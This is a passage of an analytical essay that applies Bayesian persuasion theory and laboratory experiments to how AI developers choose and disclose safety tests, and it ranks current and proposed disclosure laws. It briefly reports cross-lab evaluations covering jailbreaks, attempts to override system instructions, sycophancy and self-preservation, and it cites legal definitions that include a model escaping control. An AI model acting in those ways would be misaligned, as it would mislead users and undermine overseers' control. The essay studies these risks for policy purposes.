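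Blackwell's ordering leaves many outcomes unranked, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a particular regulator would do better under the joint choice. The theorem also covers only equilibria in which nobody chooses tests at random. If a rival randomises, a party can't know how much evidence to add to reach the outcome it wants.

It is also not enough that each party could reveal everything, because a party may want an outcome that reveals only part of the truth. The ability to reveal everything would be enough if each party either always preferred more information or always preferred less.

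### Letting a rival test the model

Developers that can test only their own models are like the drug companies in the original example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that competition between them will help regulators. Giving developers the right to test rivals' models would bring the setting closer to being Blackwell-connected. These are inferences, since Gentzkow and Kamenica don't discuss AI.

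In the running example, the developer chooses test K, which raises the posterior to exactly 0.9 after a pass. Suppose a rival wants the regulator to reject the model and can run any test on it. The rival could choose a test that proves 1% of safe models safe and gives the same inconclusive result for all other models. A model that passed K but got the inconclusive result would have a posterior of 0.899, so the regulator would reject it. The developer's chance of approval would fall from 0.67 to below 0.01. The developer can avoid this by running a perfect test, which guarantees it a 0.6 chance of approval and gives the regulator its full payoff of 0.6.

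*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) extends the string method to several parties. It assumes that each party can run any test, including one whose result depends on the others' results. An outcome is then an equilibrium if and only if, at every posterior it produces, each party's string touches its payoff graph. The developer's string touches its graph at 0 and from 0.9 to 1. The rival's string touches its graph at every posterior below 0.9 and at 1. The only posteriors where both strings touch are 0 and 1, so the regulator learns the truth.

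Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, find that independent tests are usually enough to reveal the state when the parties' interests are directly opposed, even though the setting is not Blackwell-connected. With two states and a yes-or-no decision, every equilibrium reveals the state if at least two parties want different decisions and care only about the decision. The result can fail when the available tests are very limited.

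Even a weak test can be useful to the regulator if a rival can run it. Suppose the rival can run only the lenient test L, which is worthless to the regulator on its own. If the developer kept using K, the regulator would reject a model that failed L. The developer therefore switches to a test that passes all safe models and only 2.4% of dangerous ones. A pass on that test gives a posterior probability of 0.984 that the model is safe, which is high enough for approval even if the model then fails L.

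| Tests available to the rival | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| L, with the developer choosing its test after seeing L's result | 0 |
| L, with the developer choosing its test before seeing L's result | 0.51 |
| Any test | 0.60 |

If the developer sees L's result first, it can add just enough evidence to reach 0.9, as it does with a minimum test. A regulator that lets rivals run tests should therefore make the developer commit to its own test before it sees their results.

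Rivals might also agree not to test each other's models rigorously. Suppose two developers each gain 1 from their own approval and lose 0.2 from the other's. If they test each other's models rigorously, each gets 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 on average. If each lets the other rely on K, each gets 0.53 and the regulator gets nothing. Either could gain from breaking the agreement once, but developers that expect to release many more models may fear retaliation.

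### What the theorem assumes

Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that tests are free. If they aren't, each party may leave the testing to others. Suppose a test costs 0.5 and two outside evaluators each value its result at 0.4. Neither will pay for it, although together they value it at 0.8. The time that testing takes can also discourage it. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two news companies choose between a quick report and a thorough one. Thorough reporting takes time and reveals how good a company's reporters are, which on average helps its competitor. Companies that care too little about accuracy therefore publish quickly. If neither may publish before a fixed date, any company that cares about accuracy at all is thorough. A fixed testing period for all developers might likewise lead them to test thoroughly.

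The original theorem assumes that everyone sees all the results. In the 2016 paper, each party sees its own results privately and can withhold them but not fake them. More competition still never makes the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative as a whole. This result requires the receiver to know which tests each party ran, so it doesn't apply to a regulator who lacks that knowledge.

The parties choose their tests simultaneously. If they instead move in turn, each may withhold information it would like to reveal, because revealing it would lead others to reveal more. Competition can then fail to produce more information, even in a Blackwell-connected setting.

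The basic analysis assumes that the parties know no more than the receiver when they choose their tests. But a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous may choose a different test from one that doesn't, so the choice itself becomes evidence, which makes the analysis much harder. Ravindran and Cui find that when the parties' interests are directly opposed, they still fully reveal the state in nearly all cases, as long as no party starts out close to certain of it.

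The theorem also assumes that nobody can bury useful evidence under useless material.

Adding an outside evaluator is different from having the existing parties compete, and Gentzkow and Kamenica show that even a neutral newcomer can reduce the information disclosed. In their example, each party can publish any number of independent runs of a test for free. One party's first choice is zero runs in total and the other's is one, but both have two as their second choice. With only these two parties, every equilibrium has more than two runs. If a neutral third party publishes two, the others have no reason to add any, so two runs become an equilibrium. In a Blackwell-connected setting where all parties have the same tests, so that one party's results can make another's redundant, adding parties never makes the least informative equilibria less informative.

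### Developers that have tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) reports that it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and that both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. The Claude models were good at following system instructions when users tried to override them. They were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

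Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as sycophancy, self-preservation and helping with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly matched its own existing research priorities, but that some tests covered areas it had not focused on.

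The exercise shows that rivals can run different tests and publish unflattering results. It is weak evidence about what they would do if approval depended on the results, because the models were already on the market and the companies were cooperating. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, since each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. In one set of tests, OpenAI reused prompts developed by attacking its own models, so the tests could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. A rival with these limits can't produce all the evidence the developer can, so the setting still isn't Blackwell-connected.

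The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies later discussed a binding agreement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, says the talks took place earlier in 2026. Each would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

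OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal to test each other's AI but abandoned it at the contract stage for unknown reasons, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors that relies on second-hand reporting. Ehsan suggests that one obstacle is that testers learn where a rival's model fails and could use its outputs to train a cheaper copy. Another is that a documented warning from a rival would increase a company's liability if it released the model anyway. That liability could give developers a reason to test more carefully, but it also gives them a reason not to let rivals test their models.

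Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports that Elon Musk wants rival labs to review one another's advanced models before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* describes a later version in which each company would run its own safety tools on the others' models, and logs would help expose attempts to copy the models. Musk argues that developers find it harder to tailor a model to many different tests than to one. Testing before release would also let the results affect whether a model is released.

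Some developers are moving towards joint decisions instead. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. If developers can test only their own models, such a body could, under the theory, produce more information than competition would, as coordination does in the drug example. If they could fully test each other's models, the theorem implies that their joint choice would never be more informative than competition.

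Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. An evaluator that always wanted more information and could run any test for free would reveal everything. But an evaluator that relies on developers for access can run only the tests they allow, and may hold back to keep that access.

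### When firms can only give advice

Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a regulator deciding whether to permit a new technology. One firm, the incumbent, dominates the existing market, and the others currently earn nothing. If the regulator permits the technology, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good every product would be, while the regulator knows only the probabilities and suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough. The firms can make recommendations but can't prove what they know.

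An incumbent with no competitors recommends a technology only when it would improve the incumbent's product. The regulator wants that improvement too, so it follows the advice. When there are competitors, the incumbent also considers whether it would win, and it keeps quiet about a beneficial technology that would let another firm replace it. An entrant has nothing to lose, so it recommends any technology with which it would win, even a harmful one, and the regulator learns nothing about quality from its recommendation.

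Suppose each firm's product has an even chance of being better than the existing one, and the regulator rejects the technology unless the incumbent recommends it. The incumbent recommends it only if the best new product is its own and improves on the existing one. The chance of approval is therefore the chance that the best new product is an improvement, divided by the number of firms.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best product is an improvement | Chance of approval |
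|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Over 0.99 | 0.10 |

Callander and Li prove that, up to a threshold number of firms, adding firms makes the technology more promising, but the regulator approves it less often and is worse off. In this range, the regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly. The threshold rises with the regulator's aversion to harm. Beyond it, the regulator approves by default, and further competition can help the regulator by improving the best product, but also makes the regulator less likely to find out when the technology is harmful. Callander and Li also consider a temporary monopoly, which can persuade the incumbent to recommend a technology even though the incumbent will eventually lose the market as a result.

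Callander and Li's result depends on which equilibrium the firms play. With three or more firms, another equilibrium exists in which they all recommend the best policy, because the regulator can identify and ignore a single firm that deviates. Callander and Li set this equilibrium aside because it requires firms to lobby even when they have nothing to gain. A regulator that could get such firms to give honest advice would have less to fear from competition.

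The two models differ mainly in what firms know and what they can prove. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, firms start out ignorant but can produce evidence that the receiver trusts. In Callander and Li's, firms know everything but can't prove any of it, so access to each other's products wouldn't help. Reliable tests would help, because an entrant with a good product could then prove its quality. In the original drug example, the evidence is reliable, but each company can provide it only about its own drug. For competition to inform an AI regulator, rivals may therefore need both access to each other's models and tests that the regulator can check.

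Callander and Li use AI as a leading example, but say their model doesn't apply where firms can give the regulator hard information. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model is a better fit for evaluation results that a regulator can reproduce, and for decisions about individual AI models. Callander and Li's model is a closer fit for predictions about how a whole class of AI systems will affect society, which no available test can settle. It is also more realistic about how much developers know before they talk to a regulator. For example, if a leading company warned against letting anyone release AI models with downloadable weights, it might be worried about the danger or about losing customers to cheaper competitors, and a regulator that couldn't test the claim wouldn't be able to tell which.

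## Checking the predictions against experiments with people

The predictions so far assume that developers choose the test that serves them best and that regulators update their beliefs correctly. Economists have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, mostly with students who could win $2 or less in a round. None of the experiments below involved AI companies or regulators.

### Commitment and verification

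In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied whether senders could lie and how firmly a plan bound them. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. Before seeing the ball, the sender publishes a plan that fixes how often it will send "red", "blue" or a blank message for each colour. It then sees the ball and can secretly revise the plan. The computer follows the original plan with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, which is the sender's degree of commitment. The sender could lie in half of the sessions, and in the other half it could send a blank but not a false colour.

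Theory predicts that when senders can lie, commitment increases the information they convey, because without it their messages are cheap talk. A fully committed sender does best by sending "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. This leaves the receiver just willing to guess red, as test K leaves the regulator just willing to approve.

If senders can't lie, commitment should reduce how much the receiver learns. Without commitment, the receiver takes a blank message to mean blue, and so learns the colour through unravelling. A committed sender can promise to send a blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, so that a blank no longer implies blue. With full commitment, the versions with and without lying should be equally informative.

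In the experiment, 384 students at New York University played 25 rounds with changing partners. The table shows the correlation, over the last ten rounds, between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideal receiver who knows how senders behave, as reported in the 2019 working paper.

| Degree of commitment | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
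| 20% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment reduced the information senders conveyed when they couldn't lie and increased it when they could, but the fall was only about a quarter of the predicted size and the rise about two-thirds. Fully committed senders disclosed more than predicted when they couldn't lie and less when they could.

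Many senders understood commitment. At 80% commitment, those who could lie published plans with a correlation of 0.43, then switched to nearly uninformative messages (0.02) once they had seen the ball. Others planned as if the plan didn't bind them, which Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness*. About three in ten strategies at 80% commitment were of this kind. A commitment-blind sender who can lie always sends "red" and persuades nobody, while one who can't lie reveals everything. A statistical model that allows for these different styles and random mistakes reproduces 70% to 80% of the unexpected gap between the two versions.

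Receivers also did not behave as the theory predicts. They became steadily more likely to guess red as the evidence for red got stronger, instead of switching to red when its posterior probability reached one half. Leaving them barely persuaded was therefore a poor strategy. Against these receivers, the most profitable plan for a fully committed sender who couldn't lie had a correlation of 0.75. The observed average of 0.77 was close to that best response, although individual senders varied widely.

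A developer that is unsure how a regulator will react has a similar reason to choose a stricter test than K. Suppose it thinks the approval threshold is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.95. K gives it a 0.33 chance of approval, while a test that reaches 0.95 gives it a 0.63 chance, so it would choose the stricter test. A regulator whose threshold was really 0.9 would then get 0.32 instead of 0.

The experiment also supports checking reports even when a developer is bound to a testing plan. Preventing false reports more than doubled the correlation when the sender was fully committed, although in theory it should have added nothing.

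### Reading silence too generously

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling with 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. A computer gave the sender a number from 1 to 5, which the sender could report or withhold but not misstate. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Receivers knew that every sender had a number. In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when the sender withholds the number.

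Senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 45% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Without feedback, receivers guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average when the sender reported nothing, so a sender with a 2 earned more by hiding it. In a version with numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.4 when the sender reported nothing, while the true average of the unreported numbers was 2.6.

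Receivers realised that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders reported slightly better numbers. Receivers in one group thought senders reported 28% of 2s, when senders actually reported 43%. They therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2.

Jin and colleagues tried several ways of correcting receivers' overestimates of hidden numbers. Letting people take turns as sender, showing them how often senders had reported each number, and multiplying the stakes by ten each made little difference. Telling players the true number after every round worked, in sessions where they also switched roles. In the last 15 of the 45 rounds, receivers in these sessions hardly overestimated hidden numbers.

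An AI regulator rarely gets such feedback, because it may never learn what a withheld evaluation found. How much this matters depends on the regulator's approval threshold. In the earlier example, the developer has a conclusive result with probability 0.7, and silence lowers the probability of safety from 0.6 to 0.31. A regulator that ignored silence would keep its estimate at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it would approve every silent developer and get 0.20, the same as if it approved all models without evidence. If it interpreted silence correctly, it would get 0.42. With a threshold of 0.9, it would reject silent developers either way, so the mistake would make no difference.

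People may disclose more bad news when asked about several things at once. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, compared senders who had one number with senders who had two and could report either, both or neither. Senders with two numbers reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% for senders with one. Senders with two numbers expected receivers to be more suspicious of a number left out, but receivers weren't. When a number wasn't reported, receivers in both versions guessed close to 3, the average of all the numbers. A form with a separate field for each evaluation might likewise lead developers to disclose more, but the effect could fade if they noticed that nobody reacted to blank fields.

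### Choosing from a large pile of results

Developers often have more results than they report. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied how people choose what to show in this situation, using 414 students at Columbia and New York University. In the experiment, the sender sees whether an urn is red or yellow, along with some balls drawn from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender shows the receiver one ball or up to three, and can't alter them. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red, and the sender earns more when that probability is higher. Both know how many balls the sender had to choose from.

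Senders showed about two-thirds of their balls on average when they had no more than they could show. With fifty to choose from, they showed at least 97% of the permitted number but picked good ones. A regulator that checked only for missing results would have noticed almost nothing wrong in the second case.

Receivers partly allowed for this selection. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82% on average if the sender had one ball and at 64% if it had fifty. The correct probability is 82% for a ball that nobody selected. If a sender with fifty balls always shows its best one, an A is almost no evidence that the urn is red, because fifty balls from the yellow urn also include at least one A more than 99% of the time.

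Across the treatments, receivers made between about 64% and 80% of the correction needed, given how senders actually behaved. Suppose a regulator made two-thirds of the correction for a developer that ran test A five times and reported only a pass. The regulator would put the probability of safety at about 0.75, when the true figure is 0.69, and would wrongly approve the model if its approval threshold lay between the two.

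The next table shows how closely receivers' actual answers followed the colour of the urn, again as a correlation.

| Balls the sender may show | Has only that many | Has 10 | Has 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Farina and colleagues conclude that letting senders show more evidence always helps receivers. Their theory supports this, and so does the large gain when senders had ten balls. But when senders had fifty, receivers did no better when shown three balls than when shown one. The apparent fall from 0.23 to 0.15 is not statistically significant. A few results picked from a very large collection may therefore be little more useful than one.

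A rule that fixes only the number of results to disclose would have little effect here. Senders with many balls already showed as many as they could. Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that made senders with only one ball show it. The correlation stayed at 0.32 if receivers behaved as before and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted the ball correctly on average.

The gain is so small partly because some senders were already using silence honestly. Farina and colleagues classify between 9% and 18% of senders as *deception averse* in the treatments they describe in detail. When the urn was yellow, these senders held back good balls or showed bad ones, even though this lowered their earnings. Compulsory disclosure would have stopped them from withholding a misleadingly good ball.

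### Rivals and fact-checkers

The theory of competing senders predicts that a directly opposed rival will lead a developer to reveal everything. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested this with 197 students at the University of Arizona. A box holds three red balls and seven blue ones, and the first sender wants the receiver to guess red. This sender can choose a perfect detector, a partial one that also signals red for 20% of blue balls, or no detector. In one treatment, a second sender, who wants the receiver to guess blue, sees the first result and then chooses a detector.

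The theory predicts that a single sender will choose the partial detector, and single senders did so 66% of the time. It predicts that a sender with a rival will choose the perfect detector. When senders had a rival, the partial detector's share fell by 18 percentage points, but it was still the most common choice.

The rival nevertheless helped the receiver. An ideal receiver would have guessed correctly 70% of the time without evidence, 87.9% with one sender and 95.6% with two. Wu and Ye calculate that 73% of the gain from adding the second sender came from that sender's own information and 27% from changes in the first sender's behaviour. The second sender and the receiver often failed to punish the first sender for using a partial detector, so it earned the first sender as much as a perfect one. This suggests that peer testing of AI models would help regulators mainly through what rivals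 found, and that the threat of it might not make developers much more thorough.

Checking statements directly also seems to help. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler had 240 students at Utah State University play a version of the urn game in which a device flagged 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of false messages. In theory, a sender can cancel out a device that catches half of its lies by lying twice as often. With one red ball and two blue ones, a device that catches more than half should help the receiver, because the sender runs out of blue balls to lie about. In the experiment, senders lied no more often when the device was more accurate, so more accurate devices left receivers better informed. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, also found that evidence helped receivers in a game where they could check only one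 part of a two-part message.

### From students to companies and agencies

These experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Jin and colleagues warn against applying their magnitudes to real markets, where many other factors matter. The stakes were also tiny compared with the value of releasing an AI model. Participants in the New York University experiment earned $36.55 on average, including a $10 fee for showing up, and even ten times the usual payment per round is trivial by comparison.

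Companies would probably be better than students at exploiting a weak rule. They have lawyers and time to work out what a testing plan commits them to, so commitment blindness should be rarer. Deception aversion may also be weaker when a company's revenue is at stake, although an employee who objects to misleading a regulator can resist or become a whistleblower. The students' restraint in the fact-checking experiment may therefore make checks look more effective than they would be against a company.

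It is harder to say whether agencies would do better than student receivers. Agencies have statisticians and can take months over a decision. But the students had an easier problem, since they knew how many results the sender had and how likely each was, and an AI regulator usually knows neither. A regulator also sees few models, so it has less chance to learn from experience than someone who plays 45 rounds.

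In most of the experiments, participants changed partners every round so that reputations couldn't form, whereas a developer and its regulator deal with each other for years. A developer caught hiding a result could face closer scrutiny of its next model. Repeated dealings could also make officials reluctant to offend a company whose cooperation they need.

Evidence from real firms is mixed. Jin and colleagues cite work by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, which found that film studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics before release and that audiences don't fully allow for this. Farina and Leccese cite a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s, in which disclosure increased with learning.

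Dave and colleagues simulated AI evaluation with language models playing developers, funders and a regulator. Their case study varies whether benchmark designers keep their questions private, but it does not vary what developers must disclose. Simulated agents are also weak evidence about firms, and Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses to test.

### Rules that don't depend on reading silence

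A disclosure rule is safer if officials don't have to work out what silence means. The law can set the consequence in advance, for example by treating a missing required result as a fail. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, this would give the regulator 0.42 even if its staff would otherwise have ignored the missing result.

Under such a default, a developer can still fill every field with its best results. If the regulator has time to read only three of fifty results, it should draw them itself, at random, from a complete log. In the ball experiment, receivers who saw all three of a sender's balls did far better than those who saw three the sender had picked from fifty, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.15. A random draw would put the regulator in roughly the first group's position, and the developer couldn't withhold any of the three results drawn.

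The regulator could also audit some silent developers and tell the officials who handled each case what the missing results were. This would be closer to the feedback that worked in the laboratory than an annual table of disclosure rates, which resembles the feedback that didn't work.

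## Ranking the disclosure rules now in force

In December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were the two sets of rules in force in the United States and Europe on safety disclosure by developers of the most advanced AI models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's main duties start a year later. Federal proposals would go further in some respects and override the state laws.

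### What each rule requires

SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a *framework* for such models, describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without human supervision, or escaping control.

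When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. Smaller companies with equally large models must publish only basic facts, such as intended uses and supported languages. SB 53 doesn't name a test or set a pass mark. According to the committee analysis in California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

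New York's RAISE Act now follows the same template. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates a developer-funded office that can add reporting requirements later.

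Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them and to report serious incidents. Most leading Western developers have chosen to show compliance by signing a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, though Meta declined. The Code names four risks that signatories must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report with their evaluation results. The report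 must include random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered, so the AI Office sees some material that the developer didn't select.

Two voluntary practices are older than any of these laws. Developers publish *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some also let government institutes test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this with the US institute in August 2024.

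The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the largest developers would hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the evaluator would have to submit its benchmarks and methods for approval. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

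Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with Commerce and have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and never allowing Commerce to set standards for them.

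An older Senate bill, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the government do the testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy programme that developers would have to go through before putting a model on the market.

| Rule | Who chooses the tests? | Are any required? | Must every result be reported? | What does the recipient get? | Are models used only internally covered? | Does a decision depend on the results? |
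|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | Only those in its own framework | Only for assessments under the framework | Public summary | Yes, in confidential summaries to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer | As in California | As in California | Public summary | As in California | No |
| Illinois act (mostly from 2028) | Developer | As in California, plus a compliance audit | As in California | Public summary and redacted audit report | As in California | No |
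| EU Code of Practice | Developer, within the Code's terms | Yes, for four named risks | Those relevant to the risks | Detailed report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | Only in limited cases | Developer applies its own risk limits; Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| System cards | Developer | No | No | Whatever the developer publishes | Rarely | Only under the developer's own policy |
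| Government testing agreements | Institute, with the developer's cooperation | No | No duty to publish | Institute has its own results | Mainly models nearing release | Not under the agreements |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed evaluator with approved methods | Yes, for the largest developers | Evaluator may omit nothing material | Full report to Commerce, redacted one to the public | Yes | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
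| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluator | Yes, periodically | Imminent risks | Warning to Commerce | Some internal risks | A court can block a model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government | Yes | Government runs the tests | Government's own results | Testing is tied to release | Release has to wait for testing |

### Pairs that can be ranked

Documents are easiest to rank when each is drawn from another. Under SB 53, a developer first makes a full assessment, then writes a summary, then removes anything it needs to protect. If each later version is based only on the one before it, it is a garbling of that version, so the full assessment ranks highest.

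California gets little benefit from this for released models, because the law gives the state no right to the full assessment. The developer has to keep the redacted material for five years but doesn't have to hand it over. The state knows more than the public only because it receives incident reports and the summaries about internal use.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacted a publication would have to send the Department of Commerce the complete version, and Commerce could ask to see an evaluator's supporting materials. Commerce would therefore always have at least as much information as the public.

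Illinois's disclosures about a new model rank above California's, because Illinois requires essentially the same documents plus an audit report. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. The audit makes the published summaries more believable, but a developer could comply perfectly with a weak framework, so the audit may add almost no information about whether the model is dangerous.

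The auditor also has more informative evidence than the state because it has access to unredacted documents. The state's emergency agency and attorney general receive a redacted report and can ask only for a version with the same kinds of redactions. However, the auditor has no power to do anything about a dangerous model.

New York's and California's rules for new models are nearly identical, so neither ranks clearly above the other. But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, which could produce longer documents.

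### Pairs that cannot be ranked

The two states' incident rules are harder to compare. New York requires a report within three days of a developer discovering an incident. California allows fifteen days, so its reports may arrive later but contain more, because the developer has had longer to investigate. Both states allow developers to amend their reports but don't require it. An agency that has to shut something down quickly would choose New York's rule, but one that wants to understand the cause might choose California's.

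Different thresholds for reporting can also prevent a ranking. Suppose incidents are minor, serious or grave. One law requires notice of serious and grave incidents, the other only of grave ones, and under both the developer states only that a reportable incident has happened. The regulator can't tell a serious incident from a grave one under the first law, or from a minor one under the second. Neither set of notices is therefore a garbling of the other.

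If the notices also describe how severe the incident was, the first law ranks above the second, because a clerk could reproduce the second law's notices by discarding the ones it doesn't require. A legislature that lowers a reporting threshold should therefore make sure the form asks about severity, or some regulators could be worse off.

California requires developers to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. Its reports would have to explain why an incident qualified, which would usually show whether anyone was hurt, so for these two kinds of incident its reports would probably rank above California's. The full sets of reports can't quite be ranked, because the two texts define catastrophic risk slightly differently, and a few incidents might count under one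 definition but not the other.

The EU's reports can be ranked above California's summaries only if a developer bases both on the same assessments. The detailed report to the AI Office would then normally contain everything in the Californian summary. But the Code's list of risks includes manipulation, which California's doesn't, and a developer might use different tests for the two documents, in which case they can't be ranked.

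The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act can't be ranked either, because government testers and a private evaluator could each find things that the other would miss. The testers might have classified information about weapons that the evaluator lacks, while the evaluator would have access to the developer's staff, records and internal systems.

### Full reports and warnings

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both require an evaluator to warn the government of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would also give Commerce the evaluator's regular reports in full. If the same evaluator does the same work, a warning alone is a garbling of the full report, but how much the difference matters depends on who is deciding.

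Suppose the evaluation in the running example has three results: clean, doubtful and alarming. A safe model gets a clean result with probability 0.7 and a doubtful one with probability 0.3. A dangerous model gets a doubtful or an alarming result, each with probability 0.5. The evaluator either reports every result or just sends a warning when the result is alarming.

| Regulator's approval threshold | Payoff with full report | Payoff with warnings only |
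|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

If developers disclose only warnings, the regulator can't tell clean models from doubtful ones. When no warning arrives, the probability that the model is safe is 0.75, which is too low for a cautious regulator. A regulator with a threshold of 0.5 would approve the model and lose almost nothing by not seeing the full report. Warnings therefore suit a government that allows release by default, and full reports matter much more to one that wants to be convinced a model is safe before allowing its release.

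The two proposals as a whole remain unranked because their evaluators would do different work. Hashim much prefers the FRONTIER Act but thinks Anthropic's draft deals better with developers' security, failures to contain a model, and AI systems that automate AI research. A law could combine those provisions with the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules.

### What developers would send

The ranking so far compares what the rules require, not which tests developers will choose or how much they will disclose voluntarily. The theory is less favourable to the state laws on both of those points.

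A framework under SB 53 resembles a developer's commitment in Bayesian persuasion. The developer chooses its assessments in advance, publishes the plan, and must follow it and summarise the results. If a regulator decided on approval from those results, the developer would choose a test like K, which has no value to the regulator. The commitment is also loose, because a developer could change its framework after seeing a bad result, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

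The law also has a gap for tests outside the framework. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But it doesn't expressly require a developer to list every exploratory test, so a developer could try several evaluations privately and put the most flattering one in its framework. The duty to send summaries about risks from internal use applies to "any assessment" the developer makes. The framework must describe how the developer assesses these risks, but it can do so without specifying how many tests the developer will run or how hard they will be.

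In California, New York and Illinois, a developer can release a model whatever the results are. The response to bad results, if any, would come from customers, investors, courts or the developer's own staff. If most customers would use the model without any safety evidence, the theory predicts that a developer concerned only with sales will produce as little evidence as the law allows. Developers that fear liability or care about safety for its own sake have reasons to produce more.

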